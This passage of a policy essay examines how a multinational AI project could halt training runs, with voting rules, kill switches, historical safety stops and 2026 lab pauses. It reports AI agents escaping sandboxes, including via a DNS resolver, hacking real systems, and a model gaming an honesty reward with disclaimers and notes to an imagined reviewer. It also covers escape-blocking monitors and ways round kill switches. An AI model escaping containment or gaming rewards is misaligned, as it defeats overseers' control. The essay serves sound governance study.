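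The effect can be large. In one of their examples, an initiative's harm equals one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates, and with only four people there is about an even chance that someone goes ahead. By the same calculation, if any one of nine founders could stop a run whose benefit was that size, there is a 79% chance that someone would stop it.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that people who can each act alone share their data and reasoning before doing so. If they still disagree, it suggests that each ask how likely they are to be right, given that everyone else looked and decided otherwise. A prime minister about to halt a run would then have to treat the inaction of eight other governments as evidence that the run was safe. That is sensible if the others have seen the same evidence, but much less so if they haven't,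 or if they are keeping quiet because they depend on Washington for their defence.

The model also covers only honest mistakes. A founder might halt a safe run to win a larger share of the chips, and better deliberation would not prevent that.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the argument, but Armstrong thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with a possible side effect should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. He considers the curse most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories. Experts have little data on rare disasters and must rely on theory, so their estimates differ widely and the most extreme one is likely to be far from the truth.

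His malaria example suggests how to make a solo halt less risky. If one founding government could stop a run for only three days, and a joint review followed, the most pessimistic government would trigger the review but not decide the outcome.

### Requiring approval to continue

Under all these rules, a run continues until enough members object. The treaty could instead require the project to stop the run at set stages unless it gets approval to continue.

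With nine founders and six votes needed to continue, any four could stop a run by withholding approval. Under the earlier assumptions of independent judgement, a dangerous run would continue 10% of the time, compared with 52% if a halt required six votes. The founders would block a safe run less than 0.1% of the time. Governments that were absent, undecided or afraid of offending Washington would no longer help a dangerous run continue by doing nothing.

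Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a rule of this kind for a project run by the US government alone. The project would have to present a safety case to a board of technical experts and win a supermajority vote before starting the main training, starting the later training that refines the model, using the model internally, or giving it new permissions. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. She accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model in time, and concludes that pauses are likely.

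The board would judge only technical safety. It could stop the project, but other officials would decide how to negotiate with rivals afterwards. This separation would be harder to maintain in a coalition, because each founding government would want its own expert on the board and might pressure that expert to vote as it wished.

She also wants the emergency pause because a model could become dangerous between checkpoints. Any member of staff could ask a designated colleague to stop the run immediately. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the stop might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Stops longer than about an hour would need more senior approval, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt alone. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse the procedure,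 but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world that could legally develop advanced AI. It would need ways to abort training, and if it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. But they do not set out a voting rule or specify who would order a halt, so members who disagreed about what counted as proof would have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

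| Design | Who can stop a run or launch | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's treaty text | The United States, by ordinary majority | The run continues if the United States wants it to |
| Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium | Not specified | Development stops unless the consortium has proved the model safe |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's American project | Any staff member briefly, the president, or the board | The run waits at the checkpoint |
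| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States, or allies who together withhold enough votes | No launch, though some matters needed fewer votes after 60 days |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | At least four governors who together hold over a third of the votes | No new decision |

A joint project could combine these ideas by letting any founder stop a run for three days if it gave the others its evidence, and letting a second founder extend the halt to two weeks. After that, the run would resume only if six founders approved. On the earlier figures, 37% of safe runs would be halted at any one review, but only 7% would be halted for more than three days. With four reviews per run, about 84% of safe runs would stop for three days at least once. A coalition with a six-month lead could accept those delays, but one with a six-week lead would be tempted to change the rule.

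### Would a kill switch work against the host state?

Someone has to carry out a vote to halt. MacAskill would spread the project's data centres among the founding countries, with half the computing power in the United States, and give each country's leaders access to kill switches. The switches are in his summary but not in the treaty text, and he does not say whether one leader could use them alone. If one leader could, a single country such as New Zealand could override his voting rules and stop a run that every other member wanted.

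Nine switches would also give attackers nine targets. If each had a 1% chance per year of being hacked or misused, the chance of at least one incident in a given year would be 8.6%. A Chinese intelligence service that got into the least secure government's system could shut down the coalition's largest run.

MacAskill wants the switches mainly as a defence against the United States, in case it takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI. But they would be least reliable in that situation, because a switch that relies on a stop signal is useless once the United States has cut the cable. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres from outside networks anyway, for security, and notes that even the president could not then have a remote shutdown device. An ally would need its own staff inside the building, and American police could remove them.

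Engineers could reverse the default in the hardware as well, by designing chips that run only with a fresh cryptographic permission each week, signed by six of the nine founders. Couriers could carry the permissions into a disconnected site. If the host cut off its allies, the permissions would expire and the chips would stop within a week.

This lock would be harder to defeat, but the host would have the chips, the building and many of the engineers who designed the lock. The host could look for a way around it or bring in chips without one. The allies would gain whatever time that took, perhaps days and perhaps months.

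MacAskill also suggests encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, if technically feasible, so that six would have to agree to decrypt them. This would protect stored copies better than a model in training, because the chips need the weights in usable form during a run. A host that seized the site during training might be able to copy them.

The allies' most dependable control over a training run is the electricity supply to the data centres on their own soil. If a run used every site equally and had 60 days left, losing the half of the sites outside the United States would stretch the remaining time to at least 120 days. But the allies could not use this control on a run entirely in Texas. They would have to insist that the largest runs always use sites both inside and outside the United States, and accept that long-distance connections would slow training.

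Hausenloy and colleagues would build the project in a neutral country to avoid having a powerful host. A small neutral country could hardly defy nine founders, but the US government would be reluctant to move its most valuable technology there, and the site would be hard to defend.

If the American government were determined to continue a training run, a kill switch would probably do little more than delay it. The switch would work better if the White House disliked a halt but did not want to break a treaty openly. To continue the run, officials would have to break the lock while eight allies watched, including the Netherlands, whose machines the United States would need to make its next generation of chips.

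## Did earlier multinational and wartime projects stop for safety?

No joint AI project has yet had to decide whether to stop a dangerous training run, so the closest evidence comes from older projects. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator that the European organisation CERN runs near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The space shuttle Challenger was a single country's peacetime project, but its last launch is among the best-documented cases of managers overruling engineers who wanted to stop.

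### The Manhattan Project

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. If the explosion heated the air enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to his colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Bethe checked the calculation and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

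Hot air radiates energy away, so the reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than radiation removed it. In a report dated 1946, a year after the first bomb test, three of the project's scientists found that the losses always exceeded the gains, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains. At extreme temperatures, however, the margin fell to a factor of about 1.6, and the scientists recommended further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

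Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk igniting the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the work if the odds of ignition had been worse than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size equals about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe rejected the figure and said ignition was impossible.

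The physicists were right, so continuing was not a mistake in this respect. But the people who checked the danger were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their work. Their laboratory also seriously misjudged the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954. It expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

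The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over using the atomic bomb, but not over developing or testing it. President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the agreement in August 1943 to finish the bomb "at the earliest moments" by pooling their countries' scientists and resources. Each country promised not to use the bomb against others without the other's consent, according to the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*.

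The British consented to the use of the atomic bomb on 4 July 1945, 12 days before the first test. Churchill later wrote that whether to use it had never been an issue. An ally that joins a project to win a war may not want to use its veto, especially if it has contributed scientists and expects to share the results.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration between the United States and Britain should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it, according to records published by the U.S. State Department. But in August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which cut off most of the exchange. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right to be consulted on the bomb's use. An allied government relying on a treaty to halt an AI training run could find that its partner abandons the agreement, as Washington did soon after it had the weapon.

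The project also continued after Germany, its original rival, was no longer competing. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, American investigators in captured Strasbourg had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos over this, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never tried harder to speed up the work than after the surrender.

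The United States was still under pressure because it was fighting Japan, and officials hoped the bomb would end the war before an invasion. Much of the debate in those months was also about whether using the bomb was moral, not whether testing it was safe. Even so, the American lead turned out to be four years, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. This gives little support to the expectation that a long lead will make a coalition cautious.

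The project did stop once, briefly, for safety. On the morning of the first test, rain threatened to bring radioactive material down on nearby communities. The organisers waited an hour and a half for better weather, even though President Truman was at Potsdam, waiting for the result before he negotiated with Stalin.

### ITER

ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost and the others 9.1% each, according to ITER (2026). Article 14 of the founding agreement requires the project to "observe applicable laws and regulations of the Host state" on nuclear safety and licensing. The host is France, whose nuclear regulator, formerly called ASN, has no vote in the project but can forbid it to take the next step.

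ASN does this partly through hold points, stages that the builder may not pass without approval. One covers assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will hold the hot fuel in place with magnets. Workers must weld together the nine sectors of its steel vacuum vessel. ITER applied for permission in February 2021, and ASN had a year to answer.

In its letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused. Its reasons included:

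- ITER's radiation maps did not show that workers would be adequately protected.
- ITER had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight would affect the concrete slab under the machine.
- Its model of the slab left out recent design changes, as well as the fact that the slab had lifted off some of its earthquake bearings.
- The first two vessel sectors had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding might not work.

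ASN told ITER to avoid any step with those sectors that would be hard to reverse, and recommended a thorough design review with outside help. ITER had to show that assembly was safe before it could proceed, and ASN did not have to prove that the reactor would hurt anyone.

ITER's head of safety described the refusal as a normal part of licensing a new kind of machine. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) reported that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule, because the hold point concerned welding the first two sectors and the second was months from ready. ITER still lowered the first sector into the assembly pit in May.

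ITER then also found that cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which help keep the magnets cold, were cracking. Pietro Barabaschi, who had become director-general that autumn, said the only solution was to take the sector out again, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. Workers removed it in 2023. ASN reported that its 2022 inspections had revealed "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER handled some manufacturing faults.

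The regulator's refusal therefore doesn't account for the whole delay. ITER would have had to dismantle the sector anyway, and cracked pipes threaten the machine more than the public. But the hold point did keep the project from welding the sector to its neighbour, which would have made it much harder to lift out of the pit.

In 2024 ITER presented a new schedule and admitted that it could not yet make a convincing safety case for the reactor's whole life. It proposed to make the case in stages, using what it learned in each phase to justify the next. ASN thought this suited an experimental project, but warned that ITER might build the machine and then be unable to show that the later phases were safe. An AI developer takes a similar risk when it promises to use its current model to work out the safety of its next one.

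Assembly resumed in April 2025. By late November 2026 ITER had installed seven of the nine modules, each a vessel sector with its magnets and shields, and it plans to install the last two by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). ITER still needs approval to join the sectors. The regulator, called ASNR since a 2025 merger, expected ITER to apply in 2026 and complained that it was not adequately considering the effects of its many design changes.

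In April 2026 the regulator exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from rules written for pressurised equipment in ordinary nuclear plants, because magnetic forces matter far more than pressure in its design. The regulator still oversees how ITER designs and builds the vessel, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). This seems reasonable. The greater worry is that each module ITER installs makes another refusal more expensive, so the regulator will face more pressure to approve in its next decision than it did in 2022.

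### The Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN started the LHC in 2008, critics warned that its collisions might create tiny black holes that swallowed the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. People had raised similar fears in 1999 about an American collider at Brookhaven. CERN commissioned a safety study, which found no danger in 2003, and a second in 2008.

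The safety argument in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) rests mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Earth for billions of years with at least as much energy as the LHC's collisions. The Earth has survived the equivalent of many thousands of LHC programmes. Critics objected that anything a cosmic ray creates would fly off into space at great speed, while a black hole made in the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. A companion paper answered this objection with evidence from extremely dense stars, which would stop even the fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, those stars would not have survived as long as they have.

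Law articles have criticised the reviewers' independence more than their physics. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) argues that every major paper used to show that the two colliders were safe came from someone with a compromising affiliation. It also raises the possibility that particle physicists would accept a higher risk of catastrophe from their experiments than the rest of humanity would. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that disinterested experts may be scarce, since CERN says half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. The article describes all five authors of the 2008 review as CERN theorists. The review's title page lists one of them at a Russian institute, but the other four were from CERN, so the criticism mostly stands.

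CERN's governing council asked the organisation's Scientific Policy Committee for a second opinion on the review. A panel of five, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined it, and the full committee endorsed it. CERN called the committee's members independent and external. They were not CERN staff, but they advised CERN and most worked in its field.

The LHC review is still easier to trust than many company safety reports, because CERN published the argument and any physicist could check it for mistakes. Outsiders can't do the same with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, because much of the evidence is secret.

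Nobody outside CERN and its member states had clear authority to stop the collider over these fears. Physics World reported that two men sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether the LHC was safe. The French regulator examined radiation safety for more than two years, but on different terms from ITER's. A CERN safety official explained in a presentation that national laws did not apply to the organisation and that a treaty made it and France partners "on equal footing". In *Licensing procedure for LHC*, Roy (2007) advised international organisations never to waive their rights by accepting a national licensing scheme.

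ITER's founders did accept one, a few months before that presentation. The same regulator could therefore forbid a step at ITER but had to negotiate with CERN. The founders of a joint AI project would face the same choice, and their lawyers would probably give them Roy's advice.

CERN started the LHC on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a violent helium leak, and repairs took more than a year. CERN then ran the machine at about half its intended energy until it strengthened the connections in 2013 and 2014. No regulator ordered the lower energy, and until 2011 an American collider was competing with the LHC to find the Higgs boson. But CERN was protecting its own equipment, which gave it a stronger motive than a remote danger to strangers would have.

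### Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in a memo that a failed seal could kill the crew. Cold made the rubber stiff and slow to seal.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch the next morning. They did not want to fly below 12°C, the coldest temperature at which a joint had flown. NASA officials objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation, and NASA launched at about 2°C. A joint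 failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known that the engineers first recommended against it. Boisjoly testified that NASA had, in effect, left it to Thiokol's engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas the French regulator asked ITER to prove safety. With so little data, no one could have proved either that the joint would fail or that it would hold.

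They might have made a better case with the data they had. That evening they compared temperatures mostly for flights that had damaged O-rings, and those included both warm and cold days. The commission counted the undamaged flights as well:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C or warmer | 20 | 3 |
| 17°C or colder | 4 | 4 |

Overseers who collect reports only of AI incidents could miss a pattern in the same way. They would also need to know how often models did similar work without an incident.

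NASA was in a hurry to launch Challenger. It had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986, the launch had already slipped several times, and Europe's Ariane rocket was competing for commercial satellites. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives schedule pressure less weight in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that officials had gradually come to accept O-ring damage because flights kept returning safely, and that they broke no rules the night before the launch. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because a tight schedule makes it more tempting to treat each safe return as evidence of safety.

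The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. After the first loss, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months.

### Did law or the lack of a race make the difference?

| Case | Who raised the danger | Who could stop the work | Pressure to hurry | What happened |
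|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, ignition of the air | Teller, a scientist on the project | The project's leaders and the president | Very strong | Physicists ruled it out and work continued; they were right |
| ITER assembly | ITER and the French regulator | The regulator, by law; ITER itself | Weak | The regulator withheld approval; ITER later found more defects and dismantled a module |
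| LHC, black holes and strangelets | Critics outside CERN | CERN and its member states | Mild | Reviewers found no danger and CERN went ahead |
| Challenger | The contractor's engineers | Managers at NASA and the contractor | Strong | Managers overruled the engineers and seven people died |

The four cases fit the idea that outside authorities enforce stops when a regulator has legal power and nobody is racing, but they are poor evidence for it. The idea rests on one example, ITER, which was the only project with both little competition and a regulator that had legal power over the disputed step. None of the four had a strong regulator during a race, so we can't tell from them which condition mattered.

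Counting how often projects stopped is also misleading. Stopping the LHC over black holes would have achieved nothing, so CERN's decision to continue was not a failure of oversight. Of the dangers in these cases, only Challenger's was both real and wrongly dismissed. The cases are also famous ones, and people write less about launches that managers postponed, so the sample may underrepresent projects that did stop for safety.

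Urgency may also determine whether a project gets a regulator at all. Governments put ITER under a regulator partly because they were in no hurry, and kept the atomic bomb project away from outside scrutiny because they were at war. If so, a coalition racing to build frontier AI might never create the regulator it needed.

Regulators have sometimes enforced safety halts despite competition or urgency. They grounded the 737 MAX while Boeing was competing hard with Airbus. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. Britain let its trial resume within a week. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, nearly seven weeks after the pause began, even though hundreds of Americans were dying of the disease every day, the president wanted a vaccine quickly, and Pfizer and Moderna were continuing their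 own trials.

Even without a race, a regulator with legal powers can also fail if it lacks information or independence. In 2008, staff at the company that ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company did not give the regulator that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

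Scientists have sometimes paused their work without a regulator ordering it. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments. Researchers largely complied, although many were competing for the same discoveries, and the pause lasted until they agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year.

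Competition therefore makes a stop less likely but does not rule it out. A regulator seems able to enforce a stop during a race if it has legal power, its own information and some independence from the people trying to move fast. The FDA had all three long before the pandemic. Setting up such a regulator would be much harder once a race had begun.

### Where AI differs

The Manhattan Project's physicists could largely settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they agreed on how energy moves through hot air. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a model will turn against its overseers. They are more like Thiokol's engineers, with a worrying pattern, few failures to study and managers who want proof. Requiring the developer to show that the next step is safe, as ITER must, would at least put the burden of that uncertainty on the party that wants to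 go ahead.

ITER's work is also easy to see. Lowering the seventh module, which weighed about 1,400 tonnes, took 24 hours, and it is clear which weld would be hard to undo. By contrast, an AI model may acquire a dangerous ability without anyone noticing. A coalition could still place hold points before deliberate steps, such as connecting a model to the internet or using it to train its successor, but it would need constant monitoring to catch anything that went wrong between hold points.

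Finally, ITER's main potential rivals are its members. A delay to the project holds up China, Russia and the United States alike, and a private company that built a working fusion reactor first would do them little harm. But if a coalition halted its own AI training run, a rival outside it could continue, perhaps with weaker precautions. The FDA could hold up AstraZeneca's vaccine knowing that Pfizer's and Moderna's trials were subject to the same rules, whereas a coalition's regulator could not impose its rules on a laboratory in China.

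## Has competitive urgency overridden decisions to pause AI development?

Leading AI developers paused parts of their training several times in 2026, although no regulator ordered them to and their competitors kept working. Most of these pauses lasted no more than a few weeks, and no developer has yet tried a long one. Competition seems to have weakened promises about future pauses more than it has prevented short pauses after an accident.

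### Promises to pause

Appeals from outside the industry had little visible effect. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but no leading developer stopped work.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to hold back a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping training wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Supporters of the change also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

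Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to publish more about its models' risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Kaplan has a point, because the total danger hardly falls if one careful lab stops while several careless ones continue. But a promise to stop matters most when it is hardest to keep, and that is when the new rule lapses. If every developer adopted it, at most one would ever delay, and that one could resume as soon as a rival caught up. Two labs that each thought the other was ahead would both carry on. In November, the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision to change the rule.

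OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly says it is doing so.

These two policies are the clearest evidence that competition has overridden plans to pause. However, they concern hypothetical pauses, and by August 2026 both companies had stopped some of their training.

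### The pauses of 2026

The developer itself made the decision in each of these cases.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
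| Anthropic, from about August | Unauthorised access during hacking tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks; some hacking tests | Several weeks for the training | Real-time monitoring; manual review of some tasks | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached a public chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Fix the gap, then attack the system again to test it | A "competitive cost", with no figure |

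After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company announced this on 18 August but did not answer questions about when the pause began, according to Shepparton News. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the start to late July.

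Some work stopped for longer. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models to check their behaviour. Many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research was due to move first.

But OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after the pause was announced. Within a week of the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

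Anthropic disclosed its pause only afterwards, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had broken into real computer systems during outside hacking tests because a testing company had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed.

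OpenAI's second pause followed an agent's escape during training on 20 September. The agent used a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to its other most capable models and announced it on 25 September. In its November account, OpenAI dated the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October, so some of the work may have stopped for less than a week.

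The second escape came 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. Kahn concludes that the safeguards were insufficient, which suggests that the company resumed too early in August or used too weak a test. Competition is one possible explanation. Another is that the problem is hard, since OpenAI's staff had missed this route to the internet. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. An outside body with authority over the decision could have asked for more evidence first.

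Developers have also accepted delays that no public accident prompted. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because its checks could not keep up with the new ones, and it found faults in more than 10% of them. OpenAI suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

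### Did rivals slow down as well?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in the summer, each in response to its own accidents, and there is no sign that they had agreed to do so. On 2 September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal a pause, so neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had announced one by then.

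Anthropic's public statements make it harder to tell whether OpenAI's example had any influence. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed it had paused some training since the July incidents. The statements may be compatible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier argument was about whether more capable models required a pause, whereas it had paused to repair its test environments. Even so, an undisclosed pause can't encourage competitors to pause.

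The industry also kept releasing models, and both companies launched new ones two days after the second escape. These launches are weak evidence about training, because a model usually finishes its main training weeks or months before it goes on sale. For the same reason, customers might not notice the effect of a training pause until long after it ended.

OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Lasting harm is hard to see so far, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Pausing can also help a company compete. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers to a better model. Slowing down may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers, since others had resigned over safety (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue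 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

This evidence doesn't show whether a lab would stop for six months when it was about to build a decisive system. A two-week pause barely sets a lab back, reassures investors and lets staff repair something that has plainly broken. A long halt over an uncertain warning sign would be a much greater setback, and a rival that kept going might take the lead permanently. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

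### Asking everyone to slow down

Developers increasingly want someone to slow them all down at once. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

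The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. The signers, who later numbered 1,224, included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. The signers argue that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

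The letter asks only for preparations and does not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. That made it easier to sign, but a lab could endorse it and change nothing. Kaplan's signature is consistent with his defence of the February change, because both times he argued that a company can't usefully stop by itself. One OpenAI signer, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

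Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers.

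He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack other computers, so developers can now study such behaviour. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, about 7% of a year.

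Amodei proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside every frontier lab, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In his essay, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders see how fast the company is moving but doesn't slow it down.

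Anthropic's later decisions to wait 14 days between models and to delay its next training run by at least six weeks are the best evidence so far that a leading lab will accept a longer delay. It is unclear whether Anthropic would wait as long if a competitor were about to overtake it.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the September call. According to Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove its safeguards at each new threshold before continuing. The company has not said where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough, the points on which competitors are most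 likely to disagree.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The strongest argument against pausing is that someone less careful may build the dangerous technology instead. If American labs stop, Chinese labs can catch up and build the critical system first, perhaps with weaker precautions. An authoritarian government would then control the most powerful technology in the world. Anthropic's *2028* paper makes the political argument that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Chinese developers also release many of their models' weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

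The argument is stronger if AI is starting to improve itself. In an ordinary industry, a company can make up a two-month delay later. But if the first lab to automate its research pulls away from the others, that delay could decide who stays ahead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading American project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first, its Chinese rival has a 20% chance if it does, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 11%. A pause would lower the American project's own risk to 8% but give the rival more time.

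| Rival's chance of winning after the pause | Total risk if the rival is twice as dangerous (20%) | Total risk if the rival is as dangerous as the leader was (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 25% | 11% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 11.6% | 8.6% |

If the rival is twice as dangerous, the pause increases the risk once the rival's chance of winning passes 25%. If the rival is only as dangerous as the leader was before it paused, the pause reduces the risk in every row. The example includes only the risk of accidents, and someone who greatly fears Chinese dominance would rate the harm from losing higher. People who disagree about pausing therefore often disagree about how careless Chinese labs are, how close they are, or how bad it would be if they won.

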